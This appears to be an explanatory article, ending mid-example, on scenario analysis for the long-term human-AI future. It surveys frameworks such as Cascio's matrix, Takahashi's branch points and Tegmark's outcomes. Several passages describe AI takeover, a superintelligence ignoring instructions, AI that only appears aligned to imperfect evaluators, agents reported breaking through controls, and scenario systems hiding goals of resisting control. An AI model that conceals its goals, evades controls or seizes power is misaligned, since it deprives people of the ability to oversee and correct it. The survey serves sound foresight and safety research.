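# Scenario Analysis of the Long-Term Relationship Between Humanity and Advanced AI

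## What scenario analysis is and why it is applied to AI

In scenario analysis, people describe several ways the future could unfold and ask what each would mean for the decisions they face now. American military analysts developed the method in the 1950s to think about nuclear war, and oil companies, governments and climate scientists later adopted it. Researchers now also use it to study how humans and advanced AI might live together over the long run. They ask who would make the important decisions and whether people could still change the arrangement if they came to dislike it.

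A scenario describes one way the future could go, and is offered as one of a set, not as a prediction. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) examined more than 400 full and partial definitions and found that they mostly agree, despite decades of complaints in the field that the word has no settled meaning. In these definitions, a scenario concerns the future and the outside forces at work in it, is possible and plausible (roughly, coherent and reachable by known mechanisms), takes the form of a story, and belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. The sample leans towards one school, which builds scenarios in group discussion, so some of the agreement may only show that these writers learnt the same method. But climate scientists, who work largely with computer models, use a similar definition. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research,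 also defines a scenario as a plausible description based on consistent assumptions, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts".

### One idea in five forms

Suppose AI systems come to make most investment decisions in the world's largest companies. Someone could present this idea in several ways, each open to a different kind of criticism.

A forecast states how likely an event is, or when it will happen, in a form that others can later score. "There is a 40% chance that AI systems will make most investment decisions at the hundred largest companies by the end of 2040" is a forecast. Without the date and the threshold, others could not score it. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, also require precise questions. *Trouble on the horizon* (Hulme, 2024), a review of methods for anticipating invasive species, gives the example of whether foot-and-mouth disease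 will establish itself in New Zealand's livestock by 31 December 2025.

A projection is a calculation of what follows from an assumption. If AI systems make 5% of these decisions in 2027, and that share doubles every three years, it reaches half in about 2037. The arithmetic is correct even if the doubling stops in 2029. Climate science also distinguishes projections from predictions in this way. The *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* from the CPUC, California's utilities regulator, defines a prediction as an estimate of how the climate will actually evolve, and a projection as the climate's simulated response to an assumed course of emissions.

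A scenario describes how an outcome could come about. In one scenario, a few firms in the 2030s let AI systems decide where to build and which companies to buy. These firms outgrow their rivals, which then do the same. Boards still meet, but directors can no longer follow the reasoning behind the proposals they approve, and the one company whose board overrules its system loses half its market in two years. By 2050 people still own the companies but no longer run them. In a second scenario, an early and very expensive failure leads governments to require a human signature on every large investment. A critic of the first scenario has to challenge a step in it, for instance by asking why shareholders would accept directors who don't understand what they approve. Pointing out in 2050 that the second scenario came true would not refute the first.

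Unlike a scenario, a thought experiment hardly depends on the links between events. For example, if a system always makes the decision a company's board would have made with unlimited time to think, is the board in control of the company? This case has no date and no path leading to it, and it can help clarify what control means even if nobody could ever build such a system. The best-known example in AI safety is a machine whose only aim is to make paperclips. It illustrates the claim that very high intelligence is compatible with a wide range of final goals, including silly ones, so whether any company would want that many paperclips is irrelevant. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of ways to study what AI may bring, describes a video game that lets players act out the example.

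A novel about advanced AI might open on the night a junior accountant discovers that the system has been forging the board's minutes. Fiction can be as carefully researched as any planning document, but Avin points out that fiction writers have to entertain, that they feel pressure to give the AI a body (usually a robot's), and that hardly anyone holds them to account if they mislead.

### From nuclear war to oil

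The word "scenario" comes from Italy's commedia dell'arte, where it meant an outline of the plot with instructions for the people working behind the scenes. Hollywood used the term for film scripts until "screenplay" replaced it. Spaniol and Rowland repeat the story that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the discarded word to Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. Kahn reportedly liked it because it emphasized making up a story more than forecasting.

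Scenarios appealed to Kahn because he studied nuclear war and had no record of an all-out war between nuclear powers to consult. *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967) proposes them as artificial case histories that partly make up for the shortage of real ones. Writing a scenario also forces an analyst to settle details that an abstract discussion can skip, and it brings out the branch points, which are the events or conditions that determine which of several scenarios occurs.

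Critics told Kahn that only a paranoid mind could invent such crises, and that stories detached from reality would mislead readers. Kahn replied to the first charge that planners have to prepare for what can go wrong, and that plenty does go wrong in the real world. He replied to the second that scenarios are not predictions, and that a bad one discredits itself and not the method. This defense goes a little too far, because if no bad scenario can count against the method, it is hard to see what could. Kahn was more candid about another weakness, conceding that scenarios may help little or not at all with the possibilities they leave out.

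Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company, brought Kahn's approach into business. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argues that forecasts are right often enough for managers to rely on them, but fail when something large changes. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

Wack's first attempt, in 1970, was disappointing. The team combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, into four scenarios, which produced only obvious strategies that contradicted each other. The team then learnt to separate what was really uncertain from what events had already settled. Wack writes that when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone can say that the flood will reach Benares within about a week. Similarly,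 no oil exporter had both very large reserves and a use for all the money that pumping them would bring in, so the exporters would sooner or later hold production back. In September 1972 Shell's top managers saw scenarios with a supply disruption in 1975. The actual disruption came in the autumn of 1973. Even so, by Wack's count, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months after the presentations. Harvard Business Review (2013) describes the practice that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland founded at Shell as never really having been about predicting the future.

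### The standard procedure

Later practitioners turned this method into a standard procedure. Peter Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View* set out eight steps, and most current guides are variations on them. The British government's version, GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), is typical and easy to apply to AI.

Scenario analysis begins with a question and a time horizon. The question must be broad enough to cover changes from outside the immediate subject. A team that studies the future of the car will miss changes in how people get around without one, just as a team that studies the future of chatbots will miss most of what matters about AI. GO-Science suggests a horizon of at least five years, and generally ten to twenty or more.

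Next the group lists the forces driving change, under headings such as political, economic and technological, and places each on a grid by its importance and the certainty of its outcome. Important and fairly certain developments call for action now. For AI, these might include its spread through ordinary office work. Important but uncertain developments are the driving variables, whose values strongly affect which future comes about. Whether developers can control systems more capable than themselves is an obvious candidate. In most guides, the group then chooses two driving variables and crosses them to get four scenarios, a layout known as a 2x2 matrix.

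Participants then describe what work, politics and daily life would be like in each world, and avoid giving the flattering name to the world they prefer. For a project on British society and carbon emissions in 2050, GO-Science crossed social cohesion and trust with economic growth and technical progress, and named the four resulting worlds Slow Lane Society, Self-Preservation Society, Metropolitan Society and Atomised Society. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, adds numbers to the narratives where it has the data.

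The last step is to name in advance the observable events, called signposts, that would show the world moving towards one scenario. FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, a workshop guide to Schwartz's method, has participants look for such signals in the present and use them in their decisions. In the company example, a signpost might be the first stock-exchange listing of a firm with no human executives.

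### What could happen and what people want

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user needs to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how someone can reach a given target. The second kind is exploratory, and the third is normative because it starts from a future that somebody wants. The first kind is forecasting, which the paper includes because many practitioners use the word "scenario" that loosely, though it acknowledges that Kahn would have objected. Kahn's stricter usage is worth keeping because a reader who mistakes a scenario for a forecast will expect the wrong things from it.

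For AI, an exploratory study might examine what happens to democratic government if machines do nearly all paid work. A normative study would start with a world in 2060 where people still have the final say and work backwards to the laws and inventions that made it possible, which planners call backcasting. Both approaches are legitimate, but combining them can mislead readers, because including a future that the scenario writers plainly hope for is not evidence that anything leads to it.

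### Why the method suits the long-term future of AI

Nearly all writing on the subject uses three terms. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or humanity want. Developers may want things that the rest of humanity does not, so it matters which of the two is meant. An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control over the human future against human wishes.

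Superintelligence does not exist as of December 2026. But the strongest models work on their own for long stretches, complete many programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The methods developers use to align and monitor these models remain unreliable.

Scenarios are only one of the available tools, of which Avin compares about ten. Expert surveys record what informed people believe at a given time but not why, and the respondents may all be wrong in the same way. Trend extrapolation starts from measurements that few people dispute, such as computing power or test scores, but it goes wrong when a trend bends, feeds back on itself or breaks. Scenario workshops and role-play lack this numerical basis, but they let people from different fields work through how technology, politics and economics might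 affect one another. In role-play, participants take opposing parts, such as a laboratory and a government, often starting from a scenario.

Avin concludes that realistic, data-driven role-play deserves much more attention than it gets. This is one researcher's judgement, not the result of a trial, and Avin later helped develop such a game, *Intelligence Rising*. It is easier to accept Avin's premise that public discussion swings between paradise and extinction and leaves the wide range of outcomes in between unexplored. Avin calls this pattern "the half pipe of doom", a phrase borrowed from the biologist Drew Endy. A well-made set of scenarios has to include at least some of those intermediate outcomes.

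Like Kahn's problem, the long-term relationship between humans and AI also has no past cases to count. Past cases can be an incomplete guide even in fields that have many of them. Hulme reports that more than half of the alien species recorded since 1950 had never established themselves in another region before, so a watch list of known invaders would have missed them. Superintelligence can be compared to colonial conquest or the industrial revolution, but the choice of analogy largely determines the conclusion. People do estimate the probability of an AI takeover, but their estimates rest on judgement about how one would come about.

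Experts disagree on that. Avin describes two very different bad outcomes. In one, a ruthless few use robot armies and individually tailored propaganda to rule everyone else, and the machines do exactly as they are told. In the other, an unaligned superintelligent system pursues its own objective until the planet is uninhabitable, perhaps quickly, perhaps slowly. A survey that reports an average 10% chance of catastrophe may be combining the answers of people who fear the first outcome with those of people who fear the second, whereas separate scenarios keep the two distinct. The distinction matters because the remedies differ and can even conflict. Making AI more obedient, for example, helps prevent the second outcome but does nothing to stop the first.

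Scenario analysis is also applied to AI because some possible outcomes, including extinction and a successful AI takeover, would leave nobody able to correct the mistakes that led to them. A company that misjudges the oil price, by contrast, takes a loss and corrects its model. Forecasters who had given such an AI outcome probabilities of 5% and 60% would never be able to compare their accuracy after it happened. People therefore have to learn about these outcomes beforehand, and they can do so by studying a description of the steps leading to one, including the points at which somebody could still have acted differently.

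## Frameworks that divide the human-AI future into four

Writers who divide the long-term future of humans and AI into a few scenarios very often choose four, and they arrive at them in three ways. Some combine the answers to two yes-or-no questions in a 2x2 matrix. Some ask a series of questions, branching at each answer until every path ends in a scenario. Others collect the futures that people already discuss and sort them into archetypes, which are general patterns with many variations.

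The method affects how much a reader can trust that the four scenarios cover every possible future. A matrix built on two yes-or-no questions has four boxes, one for each pair of answers. If both questions have a clear answer in every possible future, the matrix is a partition, meaning that each future falls in exactly one box. A tree of yes-or-no branch points is a partition for the same reason, and needs three branch points to produce four endings. A list of archetypes is not guaranteed to be complete, so it needs a separate argument that nothing is missing.

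Four-part frameworks also classify futures by different criteria. Some use the relationship between humans and AI, such as who can refuse whom. Others use the power structure, meaning how many agents hold power and whether one dominates, or the outcome for humanity. Rule by a single AI, for example, is a power structure compatible with both paradise and extinction.

### Crossing two questions

In November 2023 the futurist Jamais Cascio wrote an essay for Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre that had asked how AI would change life by 2040. Cascio crosses two uncertainties. The first is whether people can see the role AI plays in their daily lives and, ideally, choose how they use it. The second is whether an AI can recognise that an order would break the law or violate human rights, and refuse to carry it out.

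| | AI can refuse | AI cannot refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **People can see and choose** | Careful Choices | AI as Infrastructure |
| **People cannot** | Angel on the King's Shoulder | And Then It Got Worse |

Cascio considers Careful Choices the healthiest of the four. It does not require artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities, but if AGI exists, humans and machines are probably on their way to a partnership. In AI as Infrastructure, AI is like today's corporations, influential but largely subject to human decisions, including bad ones. AGI is unlikely in that world. Angel on the King's Shoulder is a benevolent dictatorship in which ordinary people have no say and rulers use AI as an ethical adviser that can refuse their requests. Cascio thinks this scenario would best fit a world of climate emergency, and that AGI there would be on its way to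 becoming humanity's caretaker. In And Then It Got Worse, people barely notice how AI affects them, and the AI does whatever its operators tell it. Cascio finds this depressingly close to the 2020s and suspects that an AGI in such a world would grow resentful.

The idea of an AI that refuses orders comes from American military training, which teaches service members to recognise and refuse illegal orders. Cascio doubts that companies would build AI that does this without legal pressure, and expects that pressure to follow some awful event that a refusal could have prevented.

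No world can fall in two of these boxes if the questions have yes-or-no answers, but often they don't. A mortgage applicant who knows that an algorithm rejected her but has no way to object can see AI's role without being able to choose it. Commercial chatbots already refused some requests when Cascio was writing, but people can strip the refusals out of an openly available model, as Borretti (2026) points out in *Possible Futures*. The same AI may therefore be able to say no in one place but not in another.

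A matrix can also cover every future while describing only a few of them. If a superintelligence seized control and ignored every instruction, humans could not say no to it, but it could say no to them. That puts this future in the same box as Angel on the King's Shoulder, whose story about rulers with a machine for a conscience doesn't fit it at all. This gap follows from Cascio's belief that AI will not cause a cataclysm on its own, and that any such disaster would come from the greed and short-term decisions of its operators. If humanity is extinct, the question of whether people can say no to AI has no answer. Still, unlike most of the other sets of four, the matrix does describe a relationship between humans and AI.

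### Following branch points

In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2018), Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at Japan's RIKEN institute, starts from physics and engineering. He assumes that people will eventually build anything that is physically possible and profitable, that inventions spread, and that temporary imbalances of power tend to even out unless chance locks one in. Takahashi then asks how far machine intelligence can advance before something stops it.

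In the singleton scenario, one AI improves itself unchecked until it has a decisive strategic advantage, which Takahashi defines as an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents. In the multipolar scenario, a singleton is technically possible, but an external constraint, such as a treaty, keeps every AI from reaching that point. In the ecosystem scenario, machine intelligence reaches an inherent limit before any system can dominate, and the world ends up with many autonomous agents that depend on one another. Nobody can fully predict what this network will do, and nobody can switch it off, for the same reason that nobody can switch off the power grid. In the upper-bound scenario, machines built by humans never learn to operate without human instructions.

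Six constraints determine which of these comes about, and two of them concern the design of the AI. The first, on autonomy, is whether engineers can build a machine that copes with unusual situations and a changing environment as people do. Takahashi sees no physical law against it, since a system that computes what a brain computes should have a brain's abilities, but the cost is unknown. The second, on self-improvement, depends on whether an intelligent system can be divided into modules. If it can, the system can improve one module at a time, which is far easier than searching through every possible redesign of the whole. Takahashi noted that nobody had tested whether human-level intelligence can be divided this way.

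Two more constraints concern hardware. The first is energy. Erasing one bit of information takes at least k·T·ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, or about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Takahashi puts one switching operation in a modern computer at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, thousands of times more. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁶ calculations a second on about 10 watts, or around 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. An affordable machine that matches the brain is therefore physically possible, but a conventional computer far beyond it would need a great deal of energy. Quantum and molecular computers that erase nothing could escape this limit. The second constraint is the time it takes to develop new physical components. To develop better ones, an AI has to run experiments, which take as long as the physical processes involved. Simulating unknown physics usually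 takes even longer.

The last two constraints concern competition between AIs. To dominate its rivals, an AI has to predict what they will do. Takahashi argues that additional computing power generally brings only logarithmic gains in prediction, so a small lead is not enough. This is right when each further step of foresight doubles the work, since a thousand times more computing power then adds about ten steps. It is too strong when the work grows with the square of the problem's size, because the same increase then lets the AI handle a problem about 32 times as large. Takahashi also allows that an AI could gain a lead by chance and make it permanent before the others catch up. The constraint on locality comes from the speed of light. An AI spread across a continent cannot react as one mind as fast as a compact one, and if it places copies of itself everywhere instead, the copies need time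 to agree.

In the tree, the world stays at the upper bound if engineers can design neither autonomous machines nor a machine that improves itself until it becomes autonomous. If they succeed at either, demand for automation spreads autonomous agents through the whole economy and an ecosystem forms. A singleton must also overcome all the remaining constraints, either by taking control of most of the world's computing resources or by repeatedly rebuilding its own hardware. Where a singleton is possible, which of the singleton and multipolar scenarios occurs may depend on whether designers can limit the tendency of AI systems to acquire resources.

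Two of Takahashi's four scenarios can overlap. An ecosystem can consist of agents below, at or above human level, and Takahashi notes that the multipolar scenario could count as an ecosystem made up of superintelligences. The only difference is that in the multipolar scenario one of them might still gain a decisive advantage. On that reading there are three classes, and the ecosystem class includes a multipolar world that could become one of the other two.

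The upper bound has a similar problem, because Takahashi defines it in two ways, as machines that remain below human level and as machines that never act without instructions. A system that could prove theorems beyond any mathematician, but waited for someone to choose the theorem, would meet only the second definition. A fleet of delivery robots no more intelligent than dogs could run for months without supervision, and it would be an upper bound by the first definition and an ecosystem by the second.

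All four scenarios describe power structures, and human beings hardly appear in them. The singleton may look after people or kill them.

Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak's *Five Worlds of AI* (2023) uses a decision tree to sort futures by outcome. If AI progress stalls, the result is AI-Fizzle. If it doesn't, civilisation either continues in recognisable form, with Futurama as the good outcome and AI-Dystopia as the bad one, or becomes unrecognisable, with Singularia as the good outcome and Paperclipalypse as the bad one. These last four worlds form a 2x2 matrix, and AI-Fizzle covers the possibility that the matrix never applies. Aaronson and Barak do not try to be exhaustive, which is sensible, since sorting worlds into good and bad leaves no room for one that is wonderful for some people and terrible for others.

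### Sorting the futures people imagine

*Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (Dator, 2009) describes four futures derived by sorting rather than by crossing or branching. Jim Dator, of the University of Hawaii, set out to find the one true future but kept finding incompatible ones, each of which made sense if one accepted its premises. He therefore collected images of the future from company plans, laws, political speeches, science fiction, opinion polls and students' work, and concluded that they all fit into four piles "and no more". *Jim Dator's Alternative Futures and the Path to IAF's Aspirational Futures* (Bezold, 2009) reports that Dator had by then used the four for three decades.

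Continued Growth is the official view of nearly every modern government. Collapse, from any cause, leads to extinction or a lower level of development. In Discipline, people decide that growth is harmful or cannot last, and reorganise life around survival, fair distribution or fundamental values. In Transformation, technology changes humanity into something posthuman. This category includes AI, genetic engineering and space settlement. In one version that Dator gave students at the International Space University, artificially intelligent, genetically engineered beings do almost all the work and humans are one kind of intelligence among many.

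This claim covers only the futures people have imagined so far, so it cannot rule out one that nobody has thought of. Before counting, Dator also sets aside images in which little changes and those that leave the future to God. Dator admits that the categories overlap a little. A future in which an AI enforces strict ecological limits on a population of posthumans belongs to both Discipline and Transformation.

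AI can also appear in any of Dator's four types of future. *The Workflow as Medium* (Ackerman, 2025), which applies them to AI governance, connects paternalistic AI with Discipline, opaque AI with Growth while it works and Collapse if trust in it fails, and secret cooperation between AI agents with Transformation. This range makes Dator's set useful for workshops, where the aim is to get people to take an unfamiliar future seriously, but participants learn little from it about how human-AI futures differ.

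Dator also asserts, without giving a reason, that all four futures are equally probable in the long run. Each probability would depend on how one groups the futures. For example, the exercise for the space students had five futures, two of them varieties of Growth, and giving each of the five an equal chance would raise Growth from 25% to 40%.

### Sorting whole histories

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) distinguishes four families of scenarios by how technological development changes over thousands of years. Humanity dies out (extinction), civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers (recurrent collapse), development levels off not far above today's level (plateau), or it continues until the human condition has changed fundamentally (posthumanity).

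Bostrom counts a condition as posthuman if it has at least one of several features, including a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, and a large share of people whose mental abilities lie more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum. None of the features concerns who is in charge, so a population above a trillion would count as posthuman whether it governed itself or lived under an AI dictator.

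The four families are not equally stable. Recurrent collapse requires a cause that stays strong enough to bring down every civilisation but too weak to kill everyone. If each cycle has a 1% chance of ending in extinction or in escape to a higher level, the pattern has a less than 1% chance of surviving 500 cycles. A plateau might last longer, for instance under a world government with very effective surveillance, but Bostrom argues that it too becomes less likely the further ahead one looks. Over a long enough period, extinction and posthumanity are close to the only outcomes left, though a posthuman civilisation could still fall back to a lower level.

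Extinction and posthumanity also overlap. Bostrom notes that a species can die out or turn into something else, and he discusses the second case under posthumanity to avoid counting it twice. AI makes the two cases harder to separate, because he defines dying out as leaving no "meaningful replacement or continuation". If machines outlive the last human, people who agree on what happened may still disagree about whether the machines qualify as either.

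Bostrom's set leaves out a future in which humans survive but never rebuild an advanced civilisation, because he found it hard to think of a plausible collapse with that result. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) find it much easier in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*. They note that industry arose only once, in Britain, perhaps through a rare combination of circumstances, and that the cheapest fossil fuels are gone. Survivors could mine ruined cities for metal and use water power, but the paper very tentatively estimates that a society that has lost industry is roughly as likely never to regain it as to regain it.

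Baum and colleagues divide the future into status quo trajectories, in which civilisation stays broadly as it is; catastrophe trajectories, in which something severely harms it; technological transformation trajectories, in which a breakthrough such as advanced AI puts it on a different course; and astronomical trajectories, in which it spreads beyond Earth. They acknowledge that some scenarios fit several classes. They also judge that scenarios outside all four "appear unlikely", which is a weaker claim than a matrix's guarantee that every scenario falls into one of its cells.

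The overlap arises because technological transformation is a cause, whereas catastrophe and expansion into space are results. A superintelligence that wipes out humanity and then settles the galaxy belongs in three of the four classes. That outcome may count as a success for human civilisation, which Baum and colleagues define as any civilisation that traces back to the present human population, including one led by machines that humans engineered. This definition lets them consider the next billion years without deciding whether our descendants are still human, but that question is central to the relationship between humans and AI.

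### Three hard cases

Three futures fit awkwardly into almost any set of four scenarios. In one, humans gradually merge with AI until nobody can say where a person ends and the machine begins. In another, humans and AI live together peacefully for a century, and then AI takes over. In the third, AI systems have experiences and interests that deserve moral consideration in their own right.

| | Humans merge with AI | Peace for a century, then takeover | AI with moral claims |
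|---|---|---|---|
| Cascio | Neither question has a clear answer | A different box before and after | No box for an AI that refuses on its own behalf |
| Takahashi | Usually an ecosystem | Multipolar, then singleton | Not considered |
| Dator | Transformation | Depends on the year | Transformation, if anywhere |
| Bostrom | Posthumanity | Depends on what the AI does with people | Depends on who counts as a person |
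| Baum and colleagues | Technological transformation | Transformation and catastrophe | Depends on the ethical theory |

Merging between humans and AI is hardest to classify on Cascio's matrix, because a person whose memory and reasoning run partly on a machine cannot reject AI without rejecting part of themselves. Takahashi places such a person within the ecosystem, as another agent in the network, regardless of how much of them is still human. The writer Vernor Vinge had proposed the fusion of human and machine minds as one route to superintelligence. Takahashi keeps it within the ecosystem because it starts from human-level intelligence, unless the merged minds go on to rebuild their own physical components and exceed the energy limit. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) avoids the difficulty by considering only scenarios in which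 humans and AI do not merge.

The peaceful century shows the difference between sets of scenarios that describe the world at a given date and sets that describe its whole history. Cascio's four worlds are snapshots of 2040. Anyone who used them in that year would classify this future as Careful Choices and miss the eventual takeover, which matters most. Aaronson and Barak acknowledge that humanity could move from one of their worlds to another. A trajectory, as Baum and colleagues define it, includes everything that happens, so it includes the takeover, but someone living in the peaceful years cannot tell which trajectory they are on.

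*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models human and AI populations that influence each other's survival. Human control can make the AI population aligned, but once control ends, alignment gradually erodes unless humans keep rewarding it. When humans evaluate the AI imperfectly, AI lineages that only appear aligned can also do well. A period of peace in this model therefore doesn't show that peace will continue. Because the model treats AI as an evolving population, it may fit a world of many competing systems much better than one with a single AI that can protect its own goals from change.

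The change may also have no date. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, describes a newer class of scenarios about gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, politics and culture, without seizing power. Dividing scenarios by who is in control requires a point at which control changes hands, and there may be no such point in a case like the earlier one of the company boards.

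Moral claims, by contrast, rarely add a new class to the sets, but they can reverse the verdict on an existing one. AI as Infrastructure is a comfortable world if the AI is a tool, but it contains forced labour on an enormous scale if the AI has interests of its own. The matrix can't record this difference, because Cascio's AI says no only to protect the law and the rights of humans. Baum and colleagues make the same point about animals. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion of them for food in 2012, many after a life of suffering, so someone who gives animals moral weight may judge the status quo to be bad overall, however well humans are doing. They conclude that we have to decide which beings count before measuring a trajectory. Few writers on AI do this. Even *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, which is about AI that can feel,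 rates each outcome from the human perspective.

### What larger sets separate

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve outcomes in his book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. In three of them, nobody builds superintelligence because a surveillance state bans the research (1984), society returns to pre-technological life (Reversion), or humanity first destroys itself by other means (Self-destruction). In Enslaved God, humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce wealth and technology, for good or ill.

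In several others, a single AI could hold all the power, and the scenarios differ in what it does. A Benevolent Dictator enforces strict rules that most people welcome. A Protector God helps so discreetly that many doubt it exists. A Gatekeeper interferes only to stop anyone from building another superintelligence. A Zookeeper keeps some humans around, who hate it, and Conquerors get rid of humanity. Takahashi's term "singleton" can cover all five. In Descendants, AIs also replace humans, but people regard them as worthy children and accept being replaced gracefully. The remaining two are utopias in which humans, cyborgs and uploads (human minds running on computers) coexist peacefully. The Libertarian Utopia, which also includes superintelligences, relies on property rights to keep the peace, whereas the Egalitarian Utopia has abolished property and guarantees everyone an income.

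A list of twelve classes can still miss a possibility that a list of four covers. Tegmark's list has no world in which superintelligence proves impossible to build, whereas Takahashi's upper bound allows for one. Some of Tegmark's classes also depend more on how people feel than on the facts of their situation. If the subjects of a Benevolent Dictator became unhappy with its rules, their world could become a Zookeeper scenario even if the AI changed nothing.

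Hiroshi Yamakawa, another Japanese AI researcher, took the branching approach further in 2023 with a flowchart of seven yes-or-no questions. Four cover whether humanity can control the other threats to its survival, whether superintelligence is feasible, whether anyone can stop the race to build it, and whether people can keep it under control. The other three cover whether the AI is benevolent towards life on Earth, whether, if so, it tries to reduce suffering by reducing the amount of life, and whether, if it does, it should remain as life's guardian or let everything end, including itself. The paths lead to five worlds: roughly the present state of affairs, a disaster for humanity, an AI that protects life indefinitely, a gentle human extinction that the AI survives, and the end of all life.

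Unlike any of the sets of four, the flowchart contains a loop. If people can control superintelligence, they can do so only for a certain period, after which they return to something like the present and the question of control comes up again. The flowchart can therefore easily accommodate the peaceful century, in which humanity repeats the loop until one day it can no longer control superintelligence. The drawback is that some of Yamakawa's classes are very broad. The disaster world includes asteroid strikes, nuclear war, totalitarian rule and hostile AI, and Yamakawa concedes that the world with a protective AI could develop into Tegmark's Egalitarian Utopia or into the Zookeeper's cage.

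Borretti's November 2026 map has ten endings and draws a distinction that most smaller sets lack, between an AI that follows its operator's intentions and one that follows a system of values belonging to nobody in particular. If a single superintelligence with such impersonal values takes over, the result is the Singleton, in which a machine rules everyone. If the superintelligence obeys its operator instead, the result is the World State, in which everything depends on the character of the person giving the orders. Both have the same power structure in Takahashi's terms.

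Borretti also includes futures without superintelligence. In one, called Permanent Underclass, ordinary AI automates almost every job, all income comes from capital or welfare, and what people own at the time of the change permanently fixes their place in society. This happens without an AI takeover. In Takahashi's set, this world is an ecosystem if the machines act on their own and an upper bound if they wait for instructions, but people without capital would fare about the same in either case.

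## Choosing the two driving variables

A 2x2 matrix sorts futures by two variables and leaves out every other difference between them, so the choice of variables determines most of what it can show. For instance, Borretti distinguishes an AI that obeys its operator from one that follows impersonal values, but a matrix shows this distinction only if it is one of the axes.

Planners often choose the two variables by instinct. Serious Insights' *The Scenario Planning Matrix*, a practitioner's guide, starts with a vote on which uncertainties matter most. It describes getting from that vote to two axes as the hardest analysis in a scenario project and the most intuitive, and therefore the hardest to teach. Many planners never ask whether two axes suit their problem. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) reports that by then consultants and their clients had made the matrix their default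 for all scenario work.

### Five tests for a pair of axes

The UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, tells its teams to look for two drivers that have a high impact, are highly uncertain, do not depend on each other and have clear, opposite extremes. The purpose of the exercise implies a fifth test, that the variables should be causes of the outcome the group wants to understand, close enough to affect it noticeably, but not the outcome itself.

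A variable's importance depends on the question. Whether AI companies charge by the month or by the task could move billions of dollars between them, but it would hardly affect who makes the important decisions in 2100.

The UNDP suggests measuring uncertainty by having team members rate each driver from 1 to 5 and treating strong disagreement as a sign that the driver is uncertain. This is quick, but it measures only the team's opinions. Ten engineers who all expect AI to keep improving at its present speed would rule out capability as a driving variable, even though they might all be wrong. Scenarios help most with variables such as alignment, where there is too little evidence to calculate probabilities.

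Recent events can also help show which variables are uncertain. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), published by the Wharton School in November for business leaders, opens with signals from the previous six months that often point in very different directions. In one incident, AI agents broke through their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When signals about a variable conflict, its outcome is probably still open, but the conflict is weaker evidence that the variable is important. Six months of headlines overrepresent whatever went wrong in that period, and slow changes, such as people forgetting how to do work they have handed to machines, produce few headlines.

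Independent variables are harder to find than the guides suggest, because important variables are less likely to be independent. The UNDP notes that high-impact drivers often have many links to other drivers. The more things a variable influences, the more likely it is to influence the variable on the other axis. AI capability, for example, affects employment, military power, the number of people who use AI and the difficulty of controlling it, so a group that puts capability on one axis will struggle to find an equally important variable that capability doesn't affect.

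The end points of an axis fail most often because each combines two things. The UNDP's example of an axis runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption", which leaves no place for a plausible world in which rich countries adopt AI rapidly and poor ones don't. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) corrects a similar fault in the 2023 version by separating job losses from how widely people use AI.

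Clear end points also need a date and a description. GO-Science defines the lowest level of capability in 2030 as systems that automate many digital tasks but struggle with longer, open-ended ones, and the highest as systems that outperform experts in nearly all cognitive abilities. Even the lowest level is well above what AI could do when the scenarios appeared in June 2026, so a reader who took "low capability" to mean no further progress would misread the whole set.

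A driving variable can be too far from the outcome in the causal chain. For example, how much science children learn at school may influence how their country governs AI fifty years later, but through so many steps that a writer could attach almost any story to either end of the axis. A variable can also be too close to the outcome. If a group wants to know whether people will keep control of AI, an axis running from "people keep control" to "people lose control" builds the answer into the scenarios.

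### A worked example: capability and alignment

Suppose a group studying the long-term relationship between humans and AI chooses capability and alignment as its two driving variables. Capability either plateaus or becomes superhuman, and developers either solve alignment or don't.

| | Alignment solved | Alignment unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability plateaus** | AI is a reliable tool, and people make the important decisions | AI is an unreliable tool, and people make the important decisions |
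| **Capability becomes superhuman** | AI does what its developers or humanity want | AI pursues other goals, and people may be unable to stop it |

Both variables are clearly important and uncertain, but the two boxes in the top row describe nearly the same world. A misaligned system can take lasting control only if it can overcome the people who resist it, and a plateau leaves it unable to. People can notice what it does wrong, restrict it, switch it off or go back to doing the work themselves.

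GO-Science's scenarios follow this pattern. In Slow Burn, where progress slows, AI agents surprise their operators by deleting emails or documents, and attackers sometimes hijack them, but the damage is limited. In Take-Off, where AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, training has accidentally given the systems goals of resisting control and gaining influence. They conceal these goals, have significant control over critical systems, and can work together to cause severe harm.

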